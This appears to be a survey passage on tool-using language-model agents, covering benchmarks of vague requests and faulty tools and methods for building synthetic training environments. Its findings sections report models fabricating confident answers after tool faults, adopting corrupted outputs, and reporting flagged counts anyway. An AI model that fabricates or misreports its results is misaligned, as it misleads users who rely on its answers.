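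Realism is only part of the purpose. A request that lists every step leads to near-identical rollouts, which give GRPO little to learn from. Lyu and colleagues express the remedy in terms of entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when the outcome is known. They split the starting state $s_0$ into a visible instruction $I$ and a hidden context $C$,

$$s_0 \mapsto (I, C), \qquad H(a^* \mid I) \gg \epsilon,$$

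where $a^*$ is the best action and $\epsilon$ is a small number. The condition means that nobody could be sure of the best action from the instruction alone. Each answer from the user or a tool then reduces the uncertainty.

However, high uncertainty doesn't guarantee a useful mix of rewards, because a model that never asks for clarification misses the same details in every rollout. And if nearly every request in the training set lacks something, asking first is almost always safe, so the model can learn to do it without judging whether a request is complete.

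The reward adds to this second worry. It averages the share of the task's subgoals that the model reached and the share of the required exchanges with the user that it carried out. A rollout with three of four subgoals and one of two required exchanges would earn (0.75 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.625. A forbidden action, such as rebooting a system during a database repair, reduces the reward to zero. The formula deducts nothing for an unnecessary question, so $c$ is 0 in the ask-or-guess rule. However, Lyu and colleagues also mix in 4,000 search and mathematics problems, scored on the answer alone, which give the model at least some practice on requests that need no question.

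*EnvFactory* also generates requests with implicit and ambiguous wording, but it treats superfluous questions differently. An agent and a simulated user work through each task to produce a reference trajectory. A filter then removes redundant tool calls and unnecessary exchanges with the user, so the reference contains only the questions the task needed.

### Ambiguous and changing requests in customer service

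Retail-3I and Airline-3I, two sets of customer-service tasks, allow the best available comparison of how much accuracy a model loses when a request is vague but the model can ask for clarification. *Trajectory2Task* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on synthesising verifiable training tasks with complex user intents, introduced the two sets as extensions of τ²-Bench's retail and airline domains. Both sets contain general, ambiguous and changing intents, and in each task the agent talks to a simulated customer.

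Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BENCH2ROBUST*, ran seven open models on both sets. Their main subject is broken tools, but they also report a baseline in which every tool works. These are the pass rates from that baseline, in per cent:

| Model | Retail, general | Retail, ambiguous | Retail, changing | Airline, general | Airline, ambiguous | Airline, changing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
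| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 71.9 | 62.0 | 63.4 | 65.7 | 61.0 | 39.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.0 | 55.8 | 54.5 | 50.0 | 44.5 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 70.2 | 58.1 | 53.8 | 50.0 | 51.6 | 22.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.7 | 61.1 | 58.4 | 67.7 | 65.8 | 39.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 74.0 | 62.4 | 62.0 | 68.1 | 68.5 | 44.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 72.7 | 60.0 | 61.7 | 63.0 | 66.9 | 31.6 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 71.0 | 61.1 | 61.7 | 67.3 | 68.9 | 42.1 |

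In Retail, ambiguity lowered the scores of all seven models by 9.9 to 12.7 points. With 473 tasks in each condition, the margin of error on each drop is about ±6 points, so none of them is likely to be due to chance.

In Airline, by contrast, three models did worse on the ambiguous tasks and four did better, with changes from −5.5 to +3.9 points. There are only 254 tasks per condition, which widens the margin of error to more than ±8 points, so none of these changes is distinguishable from zero. A loss as large as the one in Retail should still have shown up across seven models, but the average change is less than one point.

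Each domain has exactly as many ambiguous tasks as general ones, which suggests that every ambiguous task is a vaguer version of a general one. If so, the vagueness itself probably caused the loss in Retail, and the margins above are somewhat too wide, because paired tasks give a more precise comparison. It would still be unclear why vagueness had no effect in Airline, though the missing details may have been easier to recover there, from the customer or from a booking record. Pass rates can't test this explanation because they don't distinguish a model that asked a good question from one that guessed correctly, but counting the questions in each conversation would help.

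When customers change their intent, pass rates are 23 to 31 points lower than on general tasks in Airline, and 9 to 16 points lower in Retail. The comparison with general tasks is weaker evidence because the changing-intent tasks are separate sets of a different size (279 in Retail and only 76 in Airline) and may be harder for other reasons. The Airline gap is too large to be noise, but it is unclear how much of it comes from the customer's change of mind.

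The scores within each Retail column are also oddly close together. MiniMax-M2.5 passed 91.2% of τ²-Bench's telecom tasks and Qwen3-4B-Thinking passed 21.1%, yet the smaller Qwen3-4B-Thinking was ahead on ambiguous Retail tasks, by 62.0% to 61.1%. The two may be equally good at handling vague customers. Or some of the tasks may be nearly impossible for any model to pass, because the simulated customer gives a wrong detail or because the request fits more than one outcome and the answer key accepts only one. All seven models talked to the same simulated customer, a Qwen3-235B model, so its mistakes would lower all their scores.

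### Requests that need no call

When no available tool serves the request, the model has to avoid calling one anyway. The schema of `get_stock_price` makes this harder because it requires a ticker. If the model calls the tool, it must fill in that field even when the user hasn't mentioned a company, and an invented ticker has the same format as a real one.

A fair test of this ability has to mix requests that need a tool call, a question and a refusal, and report the score for each kind separately. A model that declined everything would get a perfect score on a test with only impossible requests, and a test with only missing-value requests would reward a model that always asks. In a hypothetical test with 40 requests that need a call, 30 that need a question and 30 that need a refusal, a model that always calls a tool would score at most 40% overall and zero on the last two kinds.

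*When2Call* (cited in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, 2026) is a benchmark for this choice between calling, asking and declining. ACEBench's Special and Normal entries also partly cover this choice, and BFCL's multi-turn tasks extend it to longer conversations. Lyu and colleagues describe the BFCL tasks as a rigorous test, typically over 5 to 20 turns of tool use, of whether a model clarifies parameters and rejects errors.

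A benchmark's tool list is complete, so its designers can define exactly when no tool serves a request. A deployed model may see only the results of a catalogue search, and if none of those tools fits, the system may still contain one that does. The model should therefore search again with different words, if it can, before telling the user that the task is impossible.

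## Failed, noisy and wrong tool outputs

A model can pick the right tool, fill in the arguments correctly and still get a bad output. Its next step should depend on what it can tell from the output. An explicit fault comes with an error message. A noisy output contains the right value among irrelevant text. A silent fault looks like a normal result, but the data is incomplete, out of date or wrong.

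### What the model sees and how it should respond

In this table's examples, the model has called `get_stock_price` for Tesla, and the true price is $250. The error messages follow those in BENCH2ROBUST, a benchmark of broken tools by Chen and colleagues. The other outputs are invented.

| Fault | What the model sees | Fitting response |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout, rate limit or server error | "Error: request timed out after 30s" | Retry, then switch to another tool |
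| Rejected login | "HTTP 403 Forbidden" | Switch, or stop and report |
| Changed schema | "Required field missing" | Correct the call, or switch |
| Clutter | The price somewhere in three pages of market news | Extract the price |
| Missing data | `{"ticker": "TSLA", "price": ""}` | Retry or switch |
| Out-of-date value | `{"ticker": "TSLA", "price": 231.00}` | Cross-check |
| Wrong value | `{"ticker": "TSLA", "price": 287.50}` | Cross-check |

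If none of these responses works, the model should stop and tell the user what failed.

Whether a model should retry a failed tool or switch to another depends on how long the fault is likely to last. Suppose a tool has a 20% chance of being down for the whole task, and otherwise fails at random on 40% of calls. After one error, the chance that it is down is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4), or about 38%. After two errors in a row it is 61%, and after three it is 80%. One retry makes sense, but by the third error the model should look for another tool.

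Retrying is riskier when the call changes something. If an order to buy shares times out, the tool may still have placed it, and a second call could buy the shares twice. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, tested a crude remedy that sends every call twice. This repeated a booking, payment or message 2.36 times per run. A careful model would check whether the original call took effect before retrying.

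A cluttered output contains all the information the model needs, but the model may extract the wrong piece. For example, a page of market news might include yesterday's closing price and an analyst's target price as well as the current price.

Silent failures are harder to define. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of a collection of scientific tools, sets three conditions: the call appears to succeed, the information is inadequate for the task, and nothing adequately discloses this to the user or the model. A search that returns 100 of 5,000 records is a silent failure only if the output doesn't make clear that records are missing.

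Such faults are common in real services. Dip and colleagues sent requests with plausible mistakes to 15 public research services, and 11 failed silently in at least one way. Ten ignored a filter with a wrong name and returned the unfiltered count, which was up to 691 times too large. Three dropped a filter whose value contained a typo, such as a bad date. Six of the 14 services that allowed the test returned fewer records per page than requested, without an error.

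### How one wrong value spreads

Suppose a user wants to invest $10,000 in Tesla, and the price tool returns $200 without an error message when the true price is $250. The model divides 10,000 by 200 and orders 50 shares through a trading tool, which actually cost $12,500. If the model then reports the purchase to a budgeting tool as $10,000, the accounts are wrong as well. Each step after the price lookup follows correctly from the wrong price.

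*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) measured this kind of spread by changing one argument in a task's first tool call to a wrong but valid value. The tool then returns a correct output for the wrong input, which resembles a silent fault. The share of tasks with a wrong result rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. This rise understates the effect, because one of the models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, ran no tool in 165 of its 175 altered runs. Among runs in which the model made at least one call and every call was valid, the error rate rose from 26.3% to 71.0%.

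A model's own mistakes spread in the same way. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) found that, at a depth of six calls, small models working from their own earlier errors had lost about 70% of the accuracy they had with a correct history. The paper also warns that such estimates depend on the scoring, because a scorer that compares every call with a fixed reference marks later calls wrong even when they follow correctly from an earlier wrong value.

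### What no policy can detect

Some silent faults are undetectable for any model, however good. Let $\epsilon$ be the share of outputs that are silently wrong, and let $h$ be the history the model can see. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{fault} \mid h) = \frac{\epsilon\,P(h \mid \text{fault})}{\epsilon\,P(h \mid \text{fault}) + (1-\epsilon)\,P(h \mid \text{no fault})}$$

If wrong values look exactly like right ones and nothing else in the history bears on the question, the two likelihoods are equal and the right-hand side reduces to $\epsilon$, the base rate of faults. The probability of a fault is then the same as it was before the call. Because the policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid h)$ depends only on the history, the model responds to right and wrong values in the same way. If it rejects 30% of the wrong ones, it also rejects 30% of the right ones. Training can change this rate, but it can't make the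 rate differ between right and wrong values.

To get past this limit, a model needs evidence that would look different if the value were wrong. This can come from another tool or from the model's general knowledge, which would make a Tesla price of $2.50 suspicious. *Tools Fail* (2024), an early study of silent errors, used the example of a broken calculator, whose answers a model can compare with its own expectations. Repeating the call helps only if the fault has cleared. If two sources disagree, at least one is wrong, but the model may need a third to tell which to trust.

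Dip and colleagues demonstrated the limit with a catalogue of 400 records. The model had to report how many records matched two or three conditions, and the faulty service returned the same wrong count every time the model asked. Seven open models gave a wrong answer in 74.0% of these runs on average. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 98.6% of tasks correctly when the service worked, but gave a wrong answer in 89.4% of the runs with the faulty service. A judge model that saw the outputs but no other evidence barely helped. Even when software blocked every result the judge rejected, 70.8% of the open models' answers were still wrong.

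Extra queries supplied the missing evidence by testing whether the counts add up. Suppose the catalogue has 150 mouse samples, of which 60 are liver samples. A working service returns 60 for "mouse and liver" and 90 for "mouse and not liver", which add up to the 150 for "mouse". If the service ignores the liver condition, it returns 150 for both queries. These add up to 300, so at least one count must be wrong. Wrong answers fell to 6.1% when the same judge was given the results of this check and software blocked the counts the judge rejected.

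When the judge could only advise, 71.2% of answers were still wrong, because the models reported the count anyway in 77.4% of the runs it had flagged. Among models that received an automatic warning, a prompt that allowed the answer "cannot be determined" cut the share of wrong answers from 70.1% to 18.2%. Many of the models had apparently detected the problem but treated a number as required.

The most reliable version withheld every count that failed the check, which left 1.7% of answers wrong. It also reduced correct answers from 16.4% to 2.4%, so it mostly replaced wrong numbers with a statement that the count was unknown, which is the best available answer when the only source is broken. The check misses faults that produce wrong counts that still add up. On six new kinds of fault that Dip and colleagues wrote later, including some of this type, wrong answers fell only from 61.1% to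 24.5%.

Models also accept wrong tool outputs, even on problems they can solve without a tool. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) tested models that could solve 85.2% to 93.6% of a set of problems unaided. When a tool returned a corrupted answer, these models adopted it on 49.1% to 60.2% of the problems they had solved unaided. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that 6% to 26% of runs with a fault ended in a confident made-up answer, and traced this to models accepting bad data when they first received it.

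### Giving the model a way to check

A fair test of silent faults must give the model some way to detect them, because otherwise a failure shows only that the task was impossible. *RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) builds its benchmark around this requirement. It replays a recorded e-commerce workflow up to a chosen point, then shows the model a correct value, a plausible wrong value or an explicit error. The model then continues freely, and if it calls the original tool again, it gets the correct data. The benchmark excludes out-of-date values because the model would have no dated evidence to expose them.

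All three versions use the same 167 decision points, so their results can be compared directly. Ten recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, completed 72% to 83% of tasks when given the correct value, 51% to 56% after an open error and 28% to 40% after a silent one. They noticed between 21% and 34% of the silent errors. When a model noticed the error, it succeeded in 65.5% of runs if it called the original tool again and 38.7% if it didn't. Even when the correct value was available, models sometimes replaced it with a guess or added unsupported claims to the answer.

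Models completed fewer tasks when wrong values appeared early in the workflow than when they appeared later (31% against 40%), probably because more steps depended on the early values. This happened even though models noticed the early errors more often (26% against 12%). Only 13 of the decision points came late, so the size of these differences is uncertain.

The second output is always right in this benchmark, so a model that learned to call every tool twice would do well. This would fail in Dip and colleagues' catalogue, where the fault repeats on the second call. When Dip and colleagues sent each query twice and showed models both responses, 74.9% of answers were wrong.

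### BENCH2ROBUST's controlled faults

Chen and colleagues put a program between the model and its tools that can replace or alter any output. Each call has a 60% chance of being clean, a 26% chance of an explicit fault and a 14% chance of a silent one. With an explicit fault, the program returns an error instead of running the call, so a retry can't place the same order twice. With a silent fault, the call runs normally, but the program empties important fields in the output, sets a status back to an earlier one (such as "delivered" to "pending") or changes values by 10% to 25%.

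At these rates, only 0.6% of ten-call tasks would have no faults ($0.6^{10} \approx 0.006$), and about 17% would have six or more. To keep tasks solvable, the program stops adding random faults after five in one task. It also allows no more than two in a row on the same tool, so a third attempt always gets a clean output.

Random faults alone are a poor test of recovery. With the cap on failures, a model that repeats every failed call will succeed by the third attempt, without considering whether the tool is likely to recover. Without the cap, a model that retries sensibly could still fail by chance. In both cases, the score depends partly on luck. Random faults also make a rejected login behave like a brief timeout, so repeating the identical call often works when it wouldn't in a real service.

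Chen and colleagues therefore decide in advance what each task requires. In one scenario, every useful tool remains available and retrying is enough. In another, one of two equivalent tools fails for the whole task, and the model must switch to the other. In the last, all useful tools fail permanently, and the model should stop and hand the case to a person. These permanent failures don't count towards the cap. To make switching possible in the retail domain, they can add five alternative tools, such as one that lists all of a customer's orders when the lookup for a single order is down.

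Chen and colleagues used the impossible scenario only in training because the underlying benchmarks give no credit for stopping. Their test results therefore cover retrying and switching, but not stopping.

The tests covered seven open models on ten sets of tasks, using each benchmark's standard tools. When the tools had faults, accuracy fell in 69 of the 70 combinations of model and task set, by up to 46.7 percentage points. The exception was Qwen3-8B, which gained 6 points on a set of 50 airline tasks. That is a difference of three tasks, small enough to be random variation. The table shows pass rates in per cent on three of the ten sets, first with working tools and then with faults.

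| Model | Retail, general | Telecom | BFCL multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 71.9 → 25.2 | 21.1 → 19.3 | 31.5 → 13.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.0 → 41.9 | 25.4 → 21.1 | 26.0 → 14.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 70.2 → 49.1 | 21.1 → 16.7 | 39.5 → 19.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.7 → 58.8 | 36.8 → 25.4 | 59.5 → 26.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 74.0 → 54.1 | 38.6 → 29.8 | 50.0 → 29.0 |
| GLM-4.7 | 72.7 → 43.8 | 89.5 → 68.4 | 77.5 → 38.5 |
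| MiniMax-M2.5 | 71.0 → 61.3 | 91.2 → 71.1 | 81.5 → 54.5 |

The general Retail tasks provide the clearest evidence that accuracy with working tools doesn't predict robustness to faults. All seven models scored within 7 points of one another when the tools worked, but their scores ranged from 25.2% to 61.3% with faults. Qwen3-4B-Thinking went from slightly ahead of MiniMax-M2.5 to 36 points behind it.

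In Telecom, MiniMax-M2.5's pass rate fell from 91.2% to 71.1%. Qwen3-4B-Thinking's fell by less than 2 points, but that model had passed only about a fifth of the tasks when the tools worked.

Faults on 40% of calls are much more than most services would produce, and Chen and colleagues call this setting a stress test. They also tested Qwen3-4B-Thinking at lower fault rates on 402 retail tasks. The model passed about 64% of the tasks when the tools worked, 53.2% with faults on 5% of calls, 49.0% with faults on 10%, 35.3% with faults on 20% and 21.6% with faults on 40%. Even one fault in 20 calls therefore lowered its pass rate by about 11 percentage points.

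### Explicit faults against silent ones

BENCH2ROBUST's results by fault type seem to contradict those from RITE. They cover only one model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, before any further training:

| Fault | Chance per call | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Server error | 5% | 6.2% |
| Malformed response | 4% | 11.5% |
| Timeout | 6% | 12.4% |
| Rejected login | 3% | 13.5% |
| Changed schema | 3% | 14.9% |
| Rate limit | 5% | 15.2% |
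| Missing data | 5% | 20.6% |
| Out-of-date value | 4% | 28.9% |
| Wrong value | 5% | 33.8% |

Every explicit fault did more harm than any silent one, whereas in RITE all ten models did worse after silent errors. Consistent with RITE, *When Tools Fail* (2026), which introduces the ToolMaze benchmark, reports that recovery rates were 37.15% lower for silent faults than for explicit ones.

Part of the explanation is probably that this small model gives up too easily. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a lookup of the customer's account returned garbled text on the first call. The model immediately transferred the customer to a human, although it could have looked up the account by email address. Its attempts also averaged 10.3 steps when tools failed, down from 11.9, even though recovery normally takes extra calls.

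The benchmarks also differ in how much the corrupted value matters. Zhang and colleagues designed every task so that the right answer depended on it. BENCH2ROBUST alters values at random points, so a price that is 10% too high does no harm if the customer only wants to change a delivery address. A timeout on the same call would still interrupt the task. Tasks in BENCH2ROBUST can also contain several types of fault, so the rates in the table may not isolate the effect of each one. BENCH2ROBUST's results therefore don't show that silent faults are mild when the corrupted value matters.

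### AgentNoiseBench

BENCH2ROBUST does not alter the user's messages. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds noise to both user messages and tool outputs, in separate runs. Its five types of user noise, derived from logs of real interactions, are ambiguous instructions, contradictory instructions, irrelevant detail, drift to another topic and questions that probe the limits of the model's knowledge. Its five types of tool noise are failed calls, incomplete responses, wrong facts, misleading content and redundant text.

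A language model adds the noise by rewriting user messages or tool outputs. Wang and colleagues tuned its instructions to lower a strong reference model's performance as much as possible while keeping each task solvable, and used the same instructions to test every model. The noise is therefore harsher than accidents would normally produce.

They tested 24 models by their own count, including GPT-5.2, o3 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The tasks came from τ²-Bench, from VitaBench, which simulates services such as food delivery, and from two sets of search questions. The search questions involve no conversation with a user, so they received only tool noise. Averaging the paper's results over all the models, and counting versions with and without extended reasoning separately, gives these success rates:

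| Tasks | No noise | Tool noise | User noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | 63.6% | 41.8% | 56.5% |
| VitaBench | 41.4% | 31.8% | 33.5% |
| Search | 36.4% | 29.2% | – |

Wang and colleagues report an average drop of 20.8%, which fits their results only as a relative drop, because the average loss over the five noisy conditions is about 11 percentage points. They conclude that models are more sensitive to tool noise than to user noise. The difference is clear in τ²-Bench, where tool noise lowered performance about three times as much as user noise did, but in VitaBench it is less than 2 points.

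Failed calls were the most damaging type of tool noise, with an average score of 0.31. This agrees with BENCH2ROBUST, but the detailed results show signs of a copying error. In the airline tasks, 15 of 16 models have identical scores under misleading tool outputs and ambiguous requests, and the other model's scores differ by only 0.1 points. The ranking of individual noise types therefore deserves little weight.

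The effect of extended reasoning is also less clear than the paper suggests. Wang and colleagues report that reasoning models were less robust in most scenarios, and suggest that the models build elaborate explanations around the noise. But in their main results, models with reasoning kept more of their original accuracy in four of the five noisy conditions. In τ²-Bench with tool noise, for example, Claude 4.5 Sonnet kept 78% of its accuracy with reasoning and 68% without it.

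For most models in AgentNoiseBench, noise did the most harm in the middle of a task. Wang and colleagues suggest that models are still cautious at the start and have few choices left near the end. In RITE, the earliest errors did the most harm, but each was a single wrong value that could carry into every later step. AgentNoiseBench's noise also includes failed calls and clutter, which don't necessarily introduce a false value.

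## How synthetic tool environments are built

In reinforcement learning, the model chooses its own tool calls, and the environment has to return an output for each one. Suppose a recorded example for "What do Tesla shares cost?" contains one call, `get_stock_price` with `TSLA`, and its output. During training, the model may first call a company-search tool to confirm the ticker, which is reasonable, but the recording has no output for that call.

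A model that is still learning might place real orders if its tool calls went to live services. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Feedback-Driven Tool-Use Improvements in Large Language Models via Automated Build Environments* that online tools also suffer disruptions such as rate limits. Training also requires many calls. Du, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable End-to-End Tool-Use RL with Synthetic CodeGym*, run 4,096 rollouts per training step, and reference solutions to their tasks average 44 steps. A single training step can therefore involve more than 100,000 calls.

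Developers build synthetic environments instead. The main kinds differ in what happens when the model makes a valid call that nobody planned for:

| Kind of environment | Starting material | Response to an unexpected but valid call |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed outputs | Recorded calls and their outputs | Usually an error, because no stored output matches |
| Imitated tools | Tool descriptions and a language model | A plausible output that may contradict earlier ones |
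| Generated code with a database | API documentation, existing tasks or a theme | The correct output for the current data, if the code is right |
| Typed templates | A hierarchy of data types | A random value of the right type |
| Converted coding problems | Programming problems with known solutions | The exact result for the hidden input |

Generated code and converted coding problems give sensible responses because a program computes each output from data that stays consistent throughout the rollout.

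### Replayed outputs and imitated tools

A replay environment is a lookup table that stores each recorded output under the tool's name and arguments. The mock environment of Xu and colleagues works in much the same way. In both, a sensible search for a company could return the same error as a mistaken call if the table has no entry for it. If the rollout then fails, GRPO makes the model less likely to try that search again.

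Replay suits tools that only look things up. *ToolSpace* (Dong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses it for tools such as web search, and generates databases only for environments where a tool can change something.

Ye and colleagues extend replay by splitting a question into sub-questions and writing a tool for each. They merge tools that overlap and implement the resulting set as local Python functions. Each function contains the answer to its sub-question and returns it for valid arguments, or an error message for invalid ones. The feedback is stable, but a call that fits none of the sub-questions has no guaranteed answer.

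A language model can also simulate the tool, writing an output based on the tool's description and the earlier calls. This takes little preparation and works for any call, including the company search, but the outputs can be inconsistent. For example, an order might reappear after the agent has cancelled it. *Agent World Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds that the method is expensive because each step may need a call to a second model.

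There is some evidence that this inconsistency harms training. In Dong and colleagues' comparison, Qwen3-8B averaged 7.2 over seven benchmarks before this training, 4.0 after training with simulated tools, and 7.8 after training on Agent World Model's generated programs. But the whole drop came from one benchmark, BFCL v4, and the two training sets differed in more than the kind of tool, so the comparison is weak evidence against simulation in general.

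### Generated code: EnvFactory

In the third approach, a language model writes the tools as programs before training starts, and these programs handle the tool calls during training. A database records any changes, so a cancelled order, for example, stays cancelled.

*EnvFactory* divides this work among three language-model agents:

1. A search agent looks for gaps in the existing set of environments, reads API documentation and usage examples online, and specifies a new environment's tools.
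2. A code agent designs a database to match and writes a Python function for each tool.
3. A test agent writes test cases. It checks that the tools match their specification, run without crashing, return the expected results and change the database correctly.

If a test fails, the test agent reports the likely cause and the code agent revises the program. The loop ends when every test passes or the revision limit is reached. About 93% of attempts produced an environment, using roughly 220,000 tokens each.

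The instructions to the code agent forbid network requests, invented data and the computer's real clock. The current time is instead a field in the stored data. The same call on the same data should therefore return the same output, which keeps GRPO's comparisons fair. If the share price changed between attempts at one task, differences in reward would partly reflect the price instead of the model's choices.

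The next step is to find which tools can supply inputs to others. *EnvFactory* uses an embedding model, which turns text into numbers so that a program can measure similarity of meaning, to compare each tool's output fields with every other tool's input fields. When an output and an input are similar enough, it adds an arrow to the dependency graph from the tool that produces the output to the tool that takes the input. A language model then removes false links and adds missing ones. Without this correction, a tool such as `delete_all_notes`, which has no inputs or outputs, would have no links.

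A random walk along the arrows could still produce an impossible sequence, because a tool may need outputs from several earlier tools. *EnvFactory* therefore separates the inputs a user can supply, such as a city, from internal ones, such as the `hotel_id` that `book_hotel` requires. When the sampler picks `book_hotel`, it follows the arrows backwards to a tool that outputs the ID, such as `get_hotel_list`, and adds that tool first. It then does the same for that tool's inputs, up to three levels deep, before moving on to a tool that could follow the booking.

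A language model turns the finished sequence into a conversation. It invents a user, a scenario and a matching database, splits the sequence into turns of one to five tools, and writes a request for each turn. It then makes the requests less explicit by replacing identifiers with references, leaving out steps the agent can infer and adding some ambiguity. It may also add a related second goal.

### Working backwards to a known answer

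Building and running the tool sequence before writing the request gives a task a known answer. For example, three tools might find a company's ticker, get its share price and multiply two numbers. The generator starts with "Tesla" and 4, runs the tools in order and gets TSLA, $250 and $1,000. A language model then writes a request that reveals only the starting values, such as "What would four Tesla shares cost?" The final output, $1,000, is the answer. If the language model wrote the request first, the answer would still have to be worked out and could be wrong.

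The method can fail if the request leaves out a value. For example, "What are my Tesla shares worth?" omits the number of shares, so the stored answer no longer follows from the request. Other sequences may also be correct, since a model could do the multiplication without a tool and still reach $1,000.

In *EnvScaler*, Song, Chang and colleagues (2026) make this second objection and add that backward construction often yields low-quality tasks. They generate the starting data, then ask a language model for a challenging task that fits it, and generate programs that check the final state of the data. This avoids contrived sequences, but the tasks no longer come with solutions that have already been run.

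*EnvFactory* combines the two approaches. The sampled sequence guides the request, but later rewriting can change what the user wants. An agent therefore attempts the rewritten request several times, and the pipeline keeps the attempt that best resolves it as the reference. The calls in that reference have run in the environment, but the selection step determines whether they do what the user asked.

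### What EnvFactory's training achieved

*EnvFactory* produced 85 environments with 842 tools, along with 1,622 conversations for SFT and 953 for reinforcement learning. The table shows scores on BFCL's multi-turn tasks for three sizes of Qwen3, with Song and colleagues' released models for comparison.

| Model | Before training | EnvFactory, SFT | EnvFactory, SFT then GRPO | EnvScaler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
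| Qwen3-1.7B | 16.8 | 23.3 | 28.4 | 30.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 33.5 | 44.3 | 48.5 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.3 | 46.5 | 49.0 | 51.9 |

GRPO added 2.5 to 5.1 points to the SFT scores. The paper claims better results than earlier systems with far fewer environments. Its models have the highest average over four benchmarks at every size, but its 8B model leads EnvScaler's by only 0.7 points, and EnvScaler's models are ahead in two of the three rows above.

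On τ²-Bench's telecom tasks, all three *EnvFactory* models scored lower after training. The 8B model fell from 21.9% to 13.2%. With 114 tasks, none of the three drops is conclusive on its own, but EnvScaler's models also declined at every size. Most of *EnvFactory*'s drop was already present after SFT, so GRPO probably didn't cause it.

The paper draws stronger conclusions from two further experiments than the results support. The first compared SFT on 250 conversations with and without the rewriting that makes requests less explicit. Rewriting raised the overall BFCL multi-turn score by 0.4 to 1.0 points, which could easily be chance. The second compared training on 50, 75 and 85 environments. The paper concludes that returns diminish because going from 75 to 85 environments helped less than going from 50 to 75. But the last step added only 10 environments, compared with 25 in the step before,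 so a smaller gain would be expected even if returns were not diminishing.

### Typed templates: RandomWorld

Generated code can contain bugs that tests miss. *Procedural Environment Generation for Tool-Use Agents* (Sullivan, Hartmann and Koller, 2025) describes RandomWorld, a system that avoids most of this risk because its generated tools don't compute anything. RandomWorld starts from 73 data types, such as month names, film titles and prices. Each type has a generator that produces random examples and a recogniser that checks whether a value belongs to it. The price generator, for instance, picks a number between 1 and 5,000 with two decimal places.

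To make a tool, RandomWorld samples input and output types and prompts a language model for a plausible name and description. The language model also rates each candidate for realism, and about 11% pass. When an agent calls the tool with inputs of the right types, the tool returns random values of the output types. The environment stores these values so that repeating the call returns the same ones. An input of the wrong type produces an error.

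RandomWorld then chooses the tool calls for each task before writing the request. It adds tools whose input types match values already available, and removes any call that doesn't contribute to the final result. The language model that writes the request sees placeholders instead of tool outputs, so it can't give away intermediate answers. Another language model then tries to solve the task from the request, with hints such as the correct order of the tools. If it fails, the pipeline discards the task. Sullivan and colleagues acknowledge that this probably removes some of the hardest solvable tasks along with the badly worded ones.

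The main weakness is that nothing keeps the outputs of different tools consistent. One tool might give Tesla's current share price as $3,912.44 while another gives its highest price this year as $87.10. Cross-checking helps a model find silent faults in real services, but in a synthetic environment it would turn up contradictions even when every tool worked as designed.

Sullivan and colleagues trained two models on 12,000 of these tasks, which use random values. On new tasks with unseen tools, Llama-3.1-8B improved from 48% to 72% with GRPO and to 86% with SFT. But on NESTFUL, a benchmark of chained calls, its share of correct final answers fell from 16% to 10% with GRPO and to 4% with SFT. Qwen2.5-7B's share rose slightly, from 28% to 30% with GRPO and to 32% with SFT.

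### Coding problems as tool tasks: CodeGym

CodeGym, a system by Du and colleagues, builds tool environments from programming problems, which come with precise rules and runnable solutions. A language model splits each solution into small functions, which are offered to the agent as tools. The agent has to solve the problem by calling these tools instead of writing a program.

In one problem, the agent must find the number closest to a target in a hidden sorted list. The list is 2, 5, 9, 14, 20 and the target is 8. One tool returns the list's length and the target, another returns the number at a chosen position, and a third submits the answer. In Du and colleagues' example, the agent looks up three positions, finds 9, 2 and 5, and submits 9. The lookup tool would also have returned the correct number for any other position.

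The known answer comes from running the original solution on the hidden input. The tools may not be enough to reach that answer, so a language model writes ten programs that try to solve the task using only the tools. Du and colleagues keep the environment if at least one program passes every test. They also require 10 to 256 tool calls and at least four different tools, and they drop tasks that Qwen2.5-32B solves more than once in four attempts. This leaves about 13,000 environments and more than 80,000 tasks.

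Training on these puzzles helped with customer service, which looks nothing like them. Qwen2.5-32B gained 4.4 points on the airline tasks of the original τ-Bench and 13.0 on the retail tasks. Du and colleagues also compared training methods on an average of several benchmarks outside CodeGym:

| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | Outside benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 42.3 |
| SFT on reference solutions | 41.3 |
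| SFT on a stronger model's successful attempts | 47.9 |
| GRPO | 49.6 |

The paper concludes that SFT generalises poorly, but this is true only of SFT on the reference solutions. GRPO outperforms imitation of a stronger model by 1.7 points.

CodeGym's tools give a model little practice with temporary failures, because a call with bad arguments fails every time it is repeated. Even so, the trained 7B model kept repeating unsuccessful calls with identical arguments, so it made more calls than the larger models.

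### Larger collections and their flaws

The size of an environment collection depends partly on what its developers count as an environment.

| System | Environments | Tools | Training material |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnvScaler | 191 | 18.6 per environment | About 7,000 scenarios |
| ToolSpace | 804 | 2,042 | 34,376 trajectories |
| Agent World Model | 1,000 | 35,062 | 10,000 tasks |

Agent World Model starts with 100 popular website domains and expands them into 1,000 scenarios. It writes ten tasks for each, then the database and tools that those tasks need. With GPT-5 as the generator, 100 environments cost about $57. (*EnvFactory* credits the system with only 526 environments, possibly the number behind the model it tested.)

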